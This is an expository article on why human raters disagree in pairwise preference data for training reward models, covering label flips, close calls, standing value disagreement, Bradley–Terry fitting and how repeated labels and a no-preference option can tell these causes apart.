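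The same study illustrates how a difference in text can be mistaken for a difference in quality. For each participant, a language model selected the 15 pairs, out of 100 candidates, whose responses differed most in substance. Participants still judged the responses about the same in 148 (18%) of the 821 comparisons that passed quality checks.

To find the ceiling, a developer would need much clearer pairs than these, such as pairs with a planted fault. Without them, 80% agreement in the top grade could come from a flip rate of 11%, a typical margin of 2, or some of each.

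### How stated strength can mislead

The scale can make slips look like close calls. On the HelpSteer3 scale, a rater who means to click 1 but hits the button next to it may record −1, which reverses the preference. A rater who means 3 and misses by one records 2, which keeps the same preference but weakens it. If most wrong clicks land on a neighbouring button, the flip rate is highest among weak preferences and falls as stated strength rises. Such slips, rather than choice variability, could explain some of the rise in agreement with stated strength. Misreading need not follow this pattern, because a rater who misunderstands the prompt may be sure that the wrong response is much better.

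People also use the words differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from two companies labelled different prompts. Scale AI's annotators labelled the general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings cluster around −2 and 2. Translated's annotators labelled the multilingual prompts, and their ratings cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. If training is the reason, a 2 from Scale AI's annotators may represent the same margin as a 1 from Translated's.

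The OpenAI researchers dealt with this by setting a separate confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected that rater's labels to match their own 80% of the time. This makes raters more comparable, but it requires researchers to label part of the data themselves.

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking raters to compare the strengths of their preferences instead of grading each one. A rater who prefers A to B and C to D says which preference is stronger. If it is the first, r(A) − r(B) is larger than r(C) − r(D). The rater does not have to decide how large a difference still counts as "slightly" better. In their main experiments, however, the answers came from scores that language models had given the responses, so the experiments do not show whether people would make these comparisons more consistently than they grade on a scale.

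### Inferring strength from other signals

Response time is attractive because it takes no extra work to record. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so a rater who picks the warm reply to the nervous presenter within five seconds probably sees a larger difference than one who takes five minutes. But an answer may also be slow because the rater reads slowly, the response is long, or the rater took a break.

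*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method for such unreliable signals. The method compares signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as answers from one rater, and uses only their order. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a dummy item with a margin of zero at the bottom. It trains the reward model to make that ranking likely under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item with probability proportional to exp(margin).

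Suppose the warm reply wins quickly in one comparison and slowly in another. If the reward model predicts margins of 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one, the probability of the ranking is

exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1) + 1) × exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

If the predictions are reversed, it falls to 0.22. Training therefore raises the quick choice's margin relative to the slow one's, while the dummy item keeps both margins positive. For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty.

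In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three signals on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test set from outside the training data.

Agreement among the four raters worked best. It raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry model and matched that model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. It may have helped little because it is noisy, and because the method can rank two comparisons only when their grades differ. Response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's extra questions about strength, categories and reasons lengthened the recorded times and hid any link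 with preference.

The agreement result supports the view that raters disagree more often on close pairs. If they disagreed equally often at every margin, ranking by agreement would be no better than ranking at random, and random rankings did not improve accuracy on RewardBench 2. The support is indirect, because the agreement version also had information about how four raters split, which the Bradley–Terry model lacked, and nobody measured the margins separately.

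Agreement is also a rough measure of the margin for any single pair. Four raters are unanimous about one time in eight when two responses are exactly equal, so a unanimous vote can come from a close pair. At a margin of 2 they are unanimous only about 60% of the time, so a fairly clear pair can still produce a split vote.

### Reward-model scores

A reward model can give a margin for every pair, including those with a single label, but its scores depend on what it was trained to reward. In *Llama 2*, the safety reward model agreed with only 64.6% of the "significantly better" labels for helpfulness, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. Using the safety scores to find suspect helpfulness labels would therefore flag over a third of the raters' most confident answers. Scores can also exaggerate margins. In translation experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model trained without ties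 predicted near-certain winners for most pairs of almost equal quality.

Circularity is a more basic problem. Training on contested labels pulls the predicted margins towards zero, whatever caused the disagreement. If half of all raters clicked at random on one kind of prompt, the reward model would learn smaller margins for those prompts. An analyst would then find that disagreement gathers where the margins are small, even if the responses differed greatly in quality.

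Using separate groups of raters would remove part of this circularity. One group's answers could set the margin for each pair, and a second group's labels could show how often people disagree at that margin. The check on HelpSteer3 used this design on a small scale, and it would be more informative on the raw labels, with the outliers still included. Even then, if half of all raters always want reassurance and the other half never do, both rater groups will split evenly between the warm and blunt replies, and the pair will look near-equal although no rater finds the choice close.

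## Disagreement on pairs that are not close

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One reply expresses hope that their faith will give them strength, and the other offers the secular comfort that healing takes time. A religious rater may choose the first at once, and a secular rater the second. If both read carefully, click correctly and find the choice easy, they have a standing disagreement rather than a mistaken label or a close call, and they would probably disagree again next week.

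Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and measure how widely people differ on such choices. They recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked each to choose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. They had prepared three of the four responses to express different values, such as traditional values, secular values or a balance of the two. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned each way. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person saw only about 14 prompts on the two value dimensions in the analysis.

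Ordinary datasets probably contain fewer such pairs, because developers usually take both responses from language models, whose answers tend to reflect the same values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to a prompt from one model, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The share of split labels due to standing disagreement therefore depends partly on how the developer generated the responses.

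Experts disagree in this way too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum, and it was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, they traced the differences to clinical outlooks centred on safety, on keeping the person engaged and on cultural context. One psychiatrist also scored up to 1.69 points higher than another on a five-point scale. Differences in strictness would disappear in a comparison, because a strict rater marks both responses down, but the different outlooks would remain.

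Raters may also disagree because they are answering different questions. For Anthropic's dialogue dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. The combined labels do not record which question each rater was answering, so a refusal that is less harmful but also less helpful looks like a contested response.

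### Ten reasons for a split

*Diverging Preferences* examines why raters disagree in two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four raters judge each pair as a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also included the high-disagreement pairs that the public version leaves out. They counted a pair in either dataset as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divided.

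The researchers studied 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa of about 0.59).

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
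| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

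A prompt that asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server is underspecified. In one response the chatbot describes itself as a robust database, while in the other it imitates a command line and waits for input. Raters disagree because of style on a pair of answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, where one answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. In the refusal class, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and the chatbot declines in one response but goes along with the request in the other. The error class includes a question about finding a generator of a group in number theory. One response recommends the Pollard rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes.

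"Errors" here means flaws in the responses, not mistakes by raters. Raters may miss such a flaw or disagree about how much it matters, and in either case the label can still record their actual judgment. The taxonomy has no category for misclicks. If a rater meant to choose the short necklace answer but clicked the wrong button, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity, because they inferred causes from the responses. They also classified only pairs on which raters disagreed, so the shares do not show whether length differences are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which raters agreed.

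*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The examples make this plausible, but the method cannot rule out such errors, and it does not separate lasting tastes from choice variability. For example, a rater who likes both detail and brevity could choose one necklace answer on one occasion and the other on the next.

Strong preferences in both directions are better evidence of opposed judgements. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and about 11% of MultiPref pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred the first response and at least one other significantly preferred the second. (The paper prints 0.11% for MultiPref, but 74 of its 500 test pairs qualify.) But wavering can also produce this pattern. Suppose each rater perceives the margin with a logistic error and answers "significantly better" when the perceived difference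 exceeds 2. Four raters would then give significant preferences both ways 13% of the time if the responses were equal, and 11% of the time if the true margin were 1. The threshold of 2 is an assumption, but the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that strong answers do change.

### Experts against crowdworkers

If people with different backgrounds want different things, disagreement should occur mostly between groups rather than within them. MultiPref can be used to test this because each pair has four raters, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, whom Kaufmann and colleagues describe as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners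 on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups disagreed on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

But two matching votes are weak evidence of a clear preference. If all four raters are interchangeable and never call a tie, the chance that two unanimous pools name opposite winners is

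2p²(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]²,

where p is the probability of preferring the better response. This is 50% at a margin of 0, 21% at 1, 9% at 1.5 and 3.5% at 2. Choice variability alone could therefore produce the 9.2% if the typical margin were about 1.5.

The share of two–two splits that put both experts on one side and both crowdworkers on the other would be more informative, but Jha does not report it. Four raters can split two–two in six ways, and two of those divide the experts from the crowdworkers. If expertise made no difference, a third of all two–two splits would be of this kind. A larger share would show that experts and crowdworkers differ systematically. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of all pairs, so much of the disagreement is among the experts.

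Jha also sorted the pairs into thirds by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses. The pools' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% from the most widely separated. If most disagreement came from close calls, it should fall as the gap widens. Instead it rose slightly, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the gap is between the models, not between the two responses in a pair.

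The models' win rates were also fairly similar, spanning about 20 percentage points, with five of the six models within nine points of one another. Suppose two models win 60% and 40% of their comparisons against the same opponent. At their margin of 0.81, two raters disagree 43% of the time, compared with 50% at a margin of zero. Averages over thirds of the data should differ by less than that, so the close-call account predicts only a small decline, but the figures rise slightly.

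The rule for breaking ties within a pool makes a larger difference. If the two experts split between responses A and B while both crowdworkers choose B, a rule that ranks A first records a reversal between the pools, and one that ranks B first records agreement. Across the rules that Jha tried on all 10,461 pairs, the pools' majority labels differed on 36.6–49.8% of pairs, and the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5–29.8%. The figures for the three thirds average 49.9%, closest to the 49.8% from the rule with the most divergence. Jha ranked the models using a different rule, which gave 44.9% divergence. The flat trend may therefore depend on the rule, and the 2,885 unanimous pairs would give a cleaner test because they have no ties to break.

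Both pools ranked the six models in the same order despite disagreeing about many pairs. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancel in a model's average, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that raters agree about individual responses.

### One reward for two opposed groups

Suppose half of all raters are religious and prefer the reply about faith by a margin of 3, while the other half prefer the secular reply by the same amount. A religious rater chooses the reply about faith with probability σ(3), or 95.3%, and a secular rater does so with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%. The share of labels for that reply is

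½ × 0.953 + ½ × 0.047 = 0.5.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns one reward to each reply. If annotators split evenly between two replies, it fits a margin of zero between their rewards, just as it would if everyone thought the replies equally good.

| Raters | Labels for the reply about faith | Two random raters disagree | Two raters from the same group disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a margin of 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
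| Half have a margin of +3, half −3 | 50% | 50% | 9% |

To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need to know which labels come from the same group or the same person. More anonymous labels would not help, as with the replies to the nervous presenter.

Two opposed groups of unequal size can be mistaken for one group with a mild preference. If 70% of raters have a margin of +3 and 30% have −3, the reply about faith receives 68% of labels, and the fitted margin is 0.76. A developer might mistake the other 32% for close calls or flipped labels, although most of them record clear preferences.

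The fitted order can also reverse the order by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, but the information matters a great deal to the others. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by a margin of 1 and 20% prefer the grant information by a margin of 5. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2. But 59% of labels favour the other content, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a margin of 0.35 in the wrong direction.

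When there are more than two responses, the researchers prove that the fitted rewards follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average chance of beating an alternative. The alternatives in the dataset can therefore change the order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal groups and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change.

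### What trained reward models predict

Real reward models have to generalise from similar pairs, so they may not fit a margin of zero to a pair that divides annotators. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority's choice or on every label separately. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

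| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters were divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models were less confident about ties, but about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. This is partly because training on the majority's choice turns a 3–1 vote into a plain win, but the pattern persists when models are trained on all the labels. A model that has learned to reward detail may predict a clear winner whenever one response is longer, even when raters are divided about length. The models also matched only 65–68% of individual labels, so a more accurate model might separate the groups more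 clearly.

Small predicted margins therefore did not help find pairs with significant preferences both ways. They scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The researchers did better with models that predict both an average and a spread of rewards for each response, reasoning that a divisive response should have a wide spread. These models scored up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still too low to classify individual pairs reliably.

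Other methods based on the margin have similar trouble. When Cho and colleagues applied PLC-DPO to MultiPref, it gave the possibility of a tie an average weight of 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called ties. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small.

Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner even when raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, one judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When raters were divided over whether to answer a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who used this judge to settle split votes would be adopting a policy on refusals rather than correcting errors.

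Data preparation can also remove the difference between a divided pair and a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a study of diverging preferences, counts each tie as half a vote for each response and discards pairs that come out even. It therefore drops both a pair with four ties and a pair with a 2–2 split between strong opposing preferences.

### When one reward is enough

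A single reward may still suit a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. Shirali and colleagues argue that such a chatbot should aim for the average reward across types of user. They prove that, under certain conditions, only weighted averages rank replies the same way no matter which reward functions the developer assumes, among those consistent with the labels. Weighting each person equally is the natural choice. In the example with margins of +3 and −3, the average margin is zero. Neither reply serves the population better overall, so the fitted margin is correct for this purpose.

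The fitted order also matches the average in some less symmetrical cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where raters' departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because opinions differ far more about the grant information than about other content. Even there, a developer may not want the average, because it could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, whereas the Borda count limits that group's influence.

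But when the fitted and average orders differ, anonymous comparisons cannot correct the mistake. Both papers prove that no method can always recover the average reward from such comparisons, however many labels it has. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but standard training favours medium ones. Pairing each label with another from the same rater allows an approximate correction.

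Even when the average is the right target, a margin of zero does not mean that raters are indifferent. If the two replies to the grieving user were equally good for everyone, the developer could choose either without giving any user a worse reply. When the groups are opposed, half of the users get a reply that is worse for them by a margin of 3, whichever one the developer chooses.

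## What repeated labels and a no-preference option can identify

An even split between the reply about faith and the secular reply could come from two opposed groups, from raters who all waver, or from raters who have no preference and pick at random. A developer would want to adapt the chatbot to its user if raters are divided, fit a margin of zero if they waver, and collect richer answers if they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues work out what anonymous labels cannot determine and which additional labels would separate the three cases.

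### What anonymous forced choices leave open

Their model scores an answer as 1 if the rater prefers the first response, −1 if the rater prefers the second and 0 if the rater has no preference. Each rater has a personal average for the pair, m, which is the average score they would produce if they could answer the same question afresh many times. Three quantities then describe the pair:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m across raters. It is 1 if everybody always prefers the first response and 0 if preferences balance.
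- Standing disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same personal average, and 1 if half always choose the first response and half always choose the second.
- The share of hidden non-preferences, α, is the proportion of answers that would be 0 if the interface allowed it.

In a forced choice, the model assumes that a rater with no preference picks either response with equal probability. These picks add nothing to the average score, so the share of labels for the first response is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous labels are enough to estimate that share, and therefore μ, but not τ or α.

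The proof also gives the range of values that remain possible. A rater who has no preference a fraction a of the time can have a personal average no larger than 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over raters gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is no larger than |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is the average of m² minus μ², which gives

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

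Every combination within these limits can occur. τ is zero when all raters have the same personal average, and it reaches its limit when no rater ever changes their answer. Mixing these two kinds of population produces every value in between. For the warm and blunt replies, where 62% of labels favour the warm one, μ is 0.24, so standing disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.94, and up to 76% of the answers could be hidden non-preferences.

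The even split is the simplest case. The table shows three populations that produce the same anonymous labels.

| Population | Anonymous forced choices | Raters who contradict themselves when asked twice | Answers with a no-preference option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 50–50 | 50% | 50–50, no ties |
| Two fixed, opposed groups | 50–50 | 0% | 50–50, no ties |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | all ties |

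Any method that uses only the first column must be wrong at least half the time in one of these populations, no matter how many labels it has.

The most favourable assumption for forced choices is that raters break ties by flipping a fair coin. If they break ties towards one response instead, the labels no longer determine even μ. For example, raters with no overall leaning could produce a 60–40 split in favour of the warm reply if 20% of their judgements are ties and they always choose the warm reply in those cases.

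### Asking the same rater twice

Two labels scored 1 or −1 have a product of 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so they differ with probability (1 − average product)/2. For two different raters, the average product is μ². For two answers from the same rater, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability of disagreement from the other gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with themselves = τ/2.

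In the earlier example of two groups with margins of +3 and −3, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater who labels the same comparison twice gives different answers 9% of the time. The gap is 41 percentage points, so τ is 0.82. If all raters had the same probability of preferring a given response, the gap would be zero.

The equation also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer can estimate average standing disagreement from as few as three labels per pair, two from one rater and one from another.

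Repeated labels suggest that standing disagreement can be a small part of total disagreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. There were four tasks, and the researchers chose texts that had divided earlier annotators. When crowdworkers judged whether a text was offensive, different people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and people disagreed with their own earlier label 25.6% of the time. The gap gives a τ of about 0.12. For a grammatical task with two possible labels, the rates were 23.8% and 19.5%, which gives a τ of about 0.09. In both tasks, the disagreement rate was only about a fifth lower when the second label came from the same person.

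These were not preference labels, and the sample was small. In *WorldJen*, one rater who judged pairs of videos twice disagreed with themselves only a third as often as different raters disagreed with each other, which points to much more standing disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot provide a comparable figure for chatbot replies, because only the participant who asked a question judged the answers to it.

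Repeated labels are rare. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. An earlier paper, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), used estimates of self-consistency to separate annotators' stable opinions from noise, then scored classifiers against those opinions. For a classifier of toxic comments, this lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

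Developers can also learn from raters' identities without repeating a pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fits a statistical model that separates item difficulty from raters' lasting tendencies and from particular raters' tendency to agree with each other. In its case study, stable differences between annotators accounted for much of the disagreement. Such a model uses information from other items, so it depends on raters behaving similarly across them.

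*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) looks for cycles instead, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This method needs no repeated labels, but a cycle isn't always a mistake. A rater might judge two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. Choice variability also produces cycles. If three responses are equally good and the rater wavers, a quarter of the possible sets of answers are cycles.

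### A worked example with a no-preference option

Repeated labels cannot distinguish raters who waver from raters who have no preference and choose at random each time. Adding a no-preference option separates them, because α is the share of raters who choose it. The option alone cannot distinguish wavering raters from groups with opposing preferences, so a developer needs both the option and repeated labels.

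In an invented example, 1,000 raters make a forced choice between the warm and blunt replies, and 600 choose the warm one. The average direction is (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2, and two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Two weeks later, 400 of the raters answer again, and 120 of them, or 30%, change their choice. Standing disagreement is therefore 2 × (0.48 − 0.30), or 0.36.

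Another 500 raters see the same pair with a no-preference option. The warm reply gets 250 votes, the blunt one gets 150, and 100 raters have no preference. This gives an α of 0.2. The average direction is again (250 − 150)/500, or 0.2, as it should be if undecided raters split evenly in the forced choice.

A τ of 0.36 does not determine how the raters are divided. Half of them might choose the warm reply 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, or 36% might always choose it and the rest choose it 37.5% of the time. In both populations, the split is 60–40 and raters contradict themselves 30% of the time. Telling the two apart would take a third answer from each rater and a large sample.

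A τ of 0.36 also does not show that the raters hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting differences in how raters understand the task count as standing disagreement too. A rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way both times will appear to have a stable taste. α combines ties with refusals and pairs that raters cannot compare, unless the interface offers a separate option for each.

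### How many labels this takes

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right classification of a pair as wavering, divided or undecided. The sizes depend on how far the true values of τ and α are from cut-offs set by the developer. For one pair at least 0.1 from both cut-offs, a 95% chance of success requires about 15,300 raters who answer twice, 61,300 single forced choices and 960 answers with a no-preference option. Halving the distance quadruples these numbers. Classifying 1,000 pairs all correctly requires about 2.4 times as many labels on each pair.

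These guarantees cover the worst case, and smaller samples are often informative. In the invented example, an ordinary 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.27 to 0.45. But even 400 repeats are far more than any real dataset has for a single pair. Estimating an average τ across many pairs needs fewer labels per pair. With 1,000 pairs, each labelled twice by one rater and once by another, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.08.

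When each pair has few labels, estimating μ from them and squaring the result can bias the estimate of τ. Chance variation makes the square too large on average, so with n forced choices per pair, the estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average. That is about 0.19 for five labels when μ is 0.2. A developer can avoid this bias by directly counting disagreements between different raters.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic labels that followed their model. The main test used 360 artificial pairs, 120 of each kind, with identical forced-choice averages for the three kinds. Each pair had 512 forced choices and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with a no-preference option. Only the rule that used all three sources reliably identified all three kinds. This confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but the test did not examine whether people satisfy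 those assumptions.

### Why a slip looks like a change of mind

This model does not distinguish slips from wavering. A rater who misclicks once and a rater who wavers both give inconsistent labels when they repeat a comparison, so the model treats both as variation within a rater.

Having one rater label the same pair repeatedly cannot separate label errors from close calls, and neither can adding labels from other raters. A rater who chooses the warm reply 90% of the time may have a preference that varies and always record it correctly, or may always prefer the warm reply and record the wrong choice 10% of the time. Either way, two of their labels for that pair will disagree 18% of the time.

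Slips also make standing disagreement look smaller than it is. Random flips at rate ε multiply each person's average by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the variance of those averages by (1 − 2ε)². With a flip rate of 0.05, a true τ of 0.44 would appear as the 0.36 in the example.

Adding more pairs does not by itself separate label errors from close calls. A hundred unrelated pairs have a hundred unknown margins, and the flip rate is also unknown. If raters share the same margins, the labels supply only a hundred choice probabilities to estimate these 101 unknowns, and repeated labels only measure the same probabilities more precisely. If the developer already knows the margins, only the flip rate remains unknown.

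A flip rate of 0.05 barely changes the rate of self-contradiction at a margin of 1, but triples it at a margin of 4. A developer could therefore estimate the flip rate from pairs whose margins are known and differ widely. Using different margins also provides a check, because a single flip rate should explain the extra contradictions at every margin. The margins cannot come from the same labels, and if they come from a second group of raters, that group's label errors will make the margins too small.

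Clear-cut check questions, such as the one with a reply that breaks off halfway, avoid the problem because the developer does not need to know exactly how much better one reply is than the other.

Repeating a check question helps distinguish random slips from consistent choices. Suppose 5% of labels favour the reply that seems obviously worse. If these are independent slips, 9.5% of raters will contradict themselves when asked again, and only about one in 400 will choose the worse reply twice. If 5% of raters truly prefer it, or always misread the question, they will choose it both times and nobody will contradict themselves.

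The likely cause of a self-contradiction therefore depends on the pair's margin. With a flip rate of 0.05 and raters who otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, about 89% of self-contradictions at a margin of 0.5 involve no flipped label, compared with about 26% at a margin of 4.

### Checking raters against themselves or an expert

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, instead use repeats to find out how carefully a rater works. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. As with the 10% assumption of Christiano and colleagues, this is equivalent to a flip rate, here (1 − η)/2.

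The usual check compares the rater's labels with an expert's. The rater and the expert agree with probability ½ + ηc/2, where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert favor the same response. If both follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same margin, c is 0.93 at a margin of 4, 0.21 at a margin of 1 and 0.06 at a margin of 0.5, so on close pairs careful and careless raters agree with the expert almost equally often. The number of labels needed to measure η grows roughly with 1/c², so a check at a margin of 1 needs about 19 times as many labels as one at a margin of 4.

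Liu and colleagues calculated the best that any such check could do on four preference datasets, using existing preference probabilities or estimates from reward models. On the three datasets where most preferences were unclear, the check needed 100 to 500 labels to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one with reasonable reliability. It needed far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. A company that audited every rater weekly would have to inspect hundreds of labels for each, so it could reasonably pay the experts to label the data instead.

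Liu and colleagues' alternative is to give raters some pairs twice. A rater's two labels match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ measures how often a careful rater is inconsistent. Repeats are more informative than an expert when 1 − δ is larger than the average of c. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a careful rater, so repeats have their largest advantage when the population's preferences are split almost evenly.

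This conclusion depends on why preferences are near one half. Liu and colleagues assume that δ is the same for every pair, but a careful rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model will contradict themselves more often when the margin is small. In the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, 1 − δ is the average of μ² + τ. If the expert is a typical member of the same population, c is the average of μ², so the advantage of self-checks is exactly the average of τ, the standing disagreement.

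If half of all raters always want reassurance and half never do, self-checks work far better than an expert, who would mark half of the careful raters wrong. If every rater finds the choice close, self-checks have no advantage, because a careful rater would contradict themselves about half the time and look careless. Liu and colleagues assumed a range of values for δ, so their comparison does not show which situation is more common.

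Their formula also treats a rater as careful on both occasions or on neither. If attention varies independently from one occasion to the next, the formula should use η² instead of η. A rater who is always consistent when careful and gives matching labels 90% of the time would then be careful on 89% of pairs, rather than 80%.

Liu and colleagues also design pay schemes based on these checks, and find that pay that rises steadily with consistency works better than a single bonus for passing a test. However, such pay could reward raters who always pick the longer reply, because they are perfectly consistent without reading either one. Check questions in which the longer reply is clearly worse would catch these raters.

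### Memory, fatigue and changing standards

The equation for τ assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their personal average is fixed, but a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Suppose every rater is equally likely to pick either response, but 30% remember their first choice and repeat it. The share of raters who contradict themselves then falls from 50% to 35%, and the developer estimates a τ of 0.30 when the true value is zero.

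Fatigue has the opposite effect. If raters make mistakes more often in the second round, they contradict themselves more and the estimate of τ is too low. Changes in taste or standards also lower the estimate. If two groups are completely opposed but 10% of raters have switched sides by the second round, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8.

Waiting longer between rounds reduces the effect of memory but gives annotators' standards more time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, one over periods of minutes to days and the other over one week to one month. Either fading memory or changing standards would cause this decline, so it doesn't show which interval is best. Annotators also drop out over long intervals. In *Consistency is Key*, 30 annotators started the first task, but the results come only from the 16 who finished both rounds,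 and they may have been more conscientious than the others.

The order of the replies also affects the estimate of τ. Suppose nobody has a preference and everyone clicks on the left reply. If the developer randomises the order for each rater but keeps it for the repeat, nobody contradicts themselves and τ appears to be 1. If the developer swaps the replies for the repeat, everyone contradicts themselves and the estimate is −1. A variance can't be negative, so this result reveals the problem.

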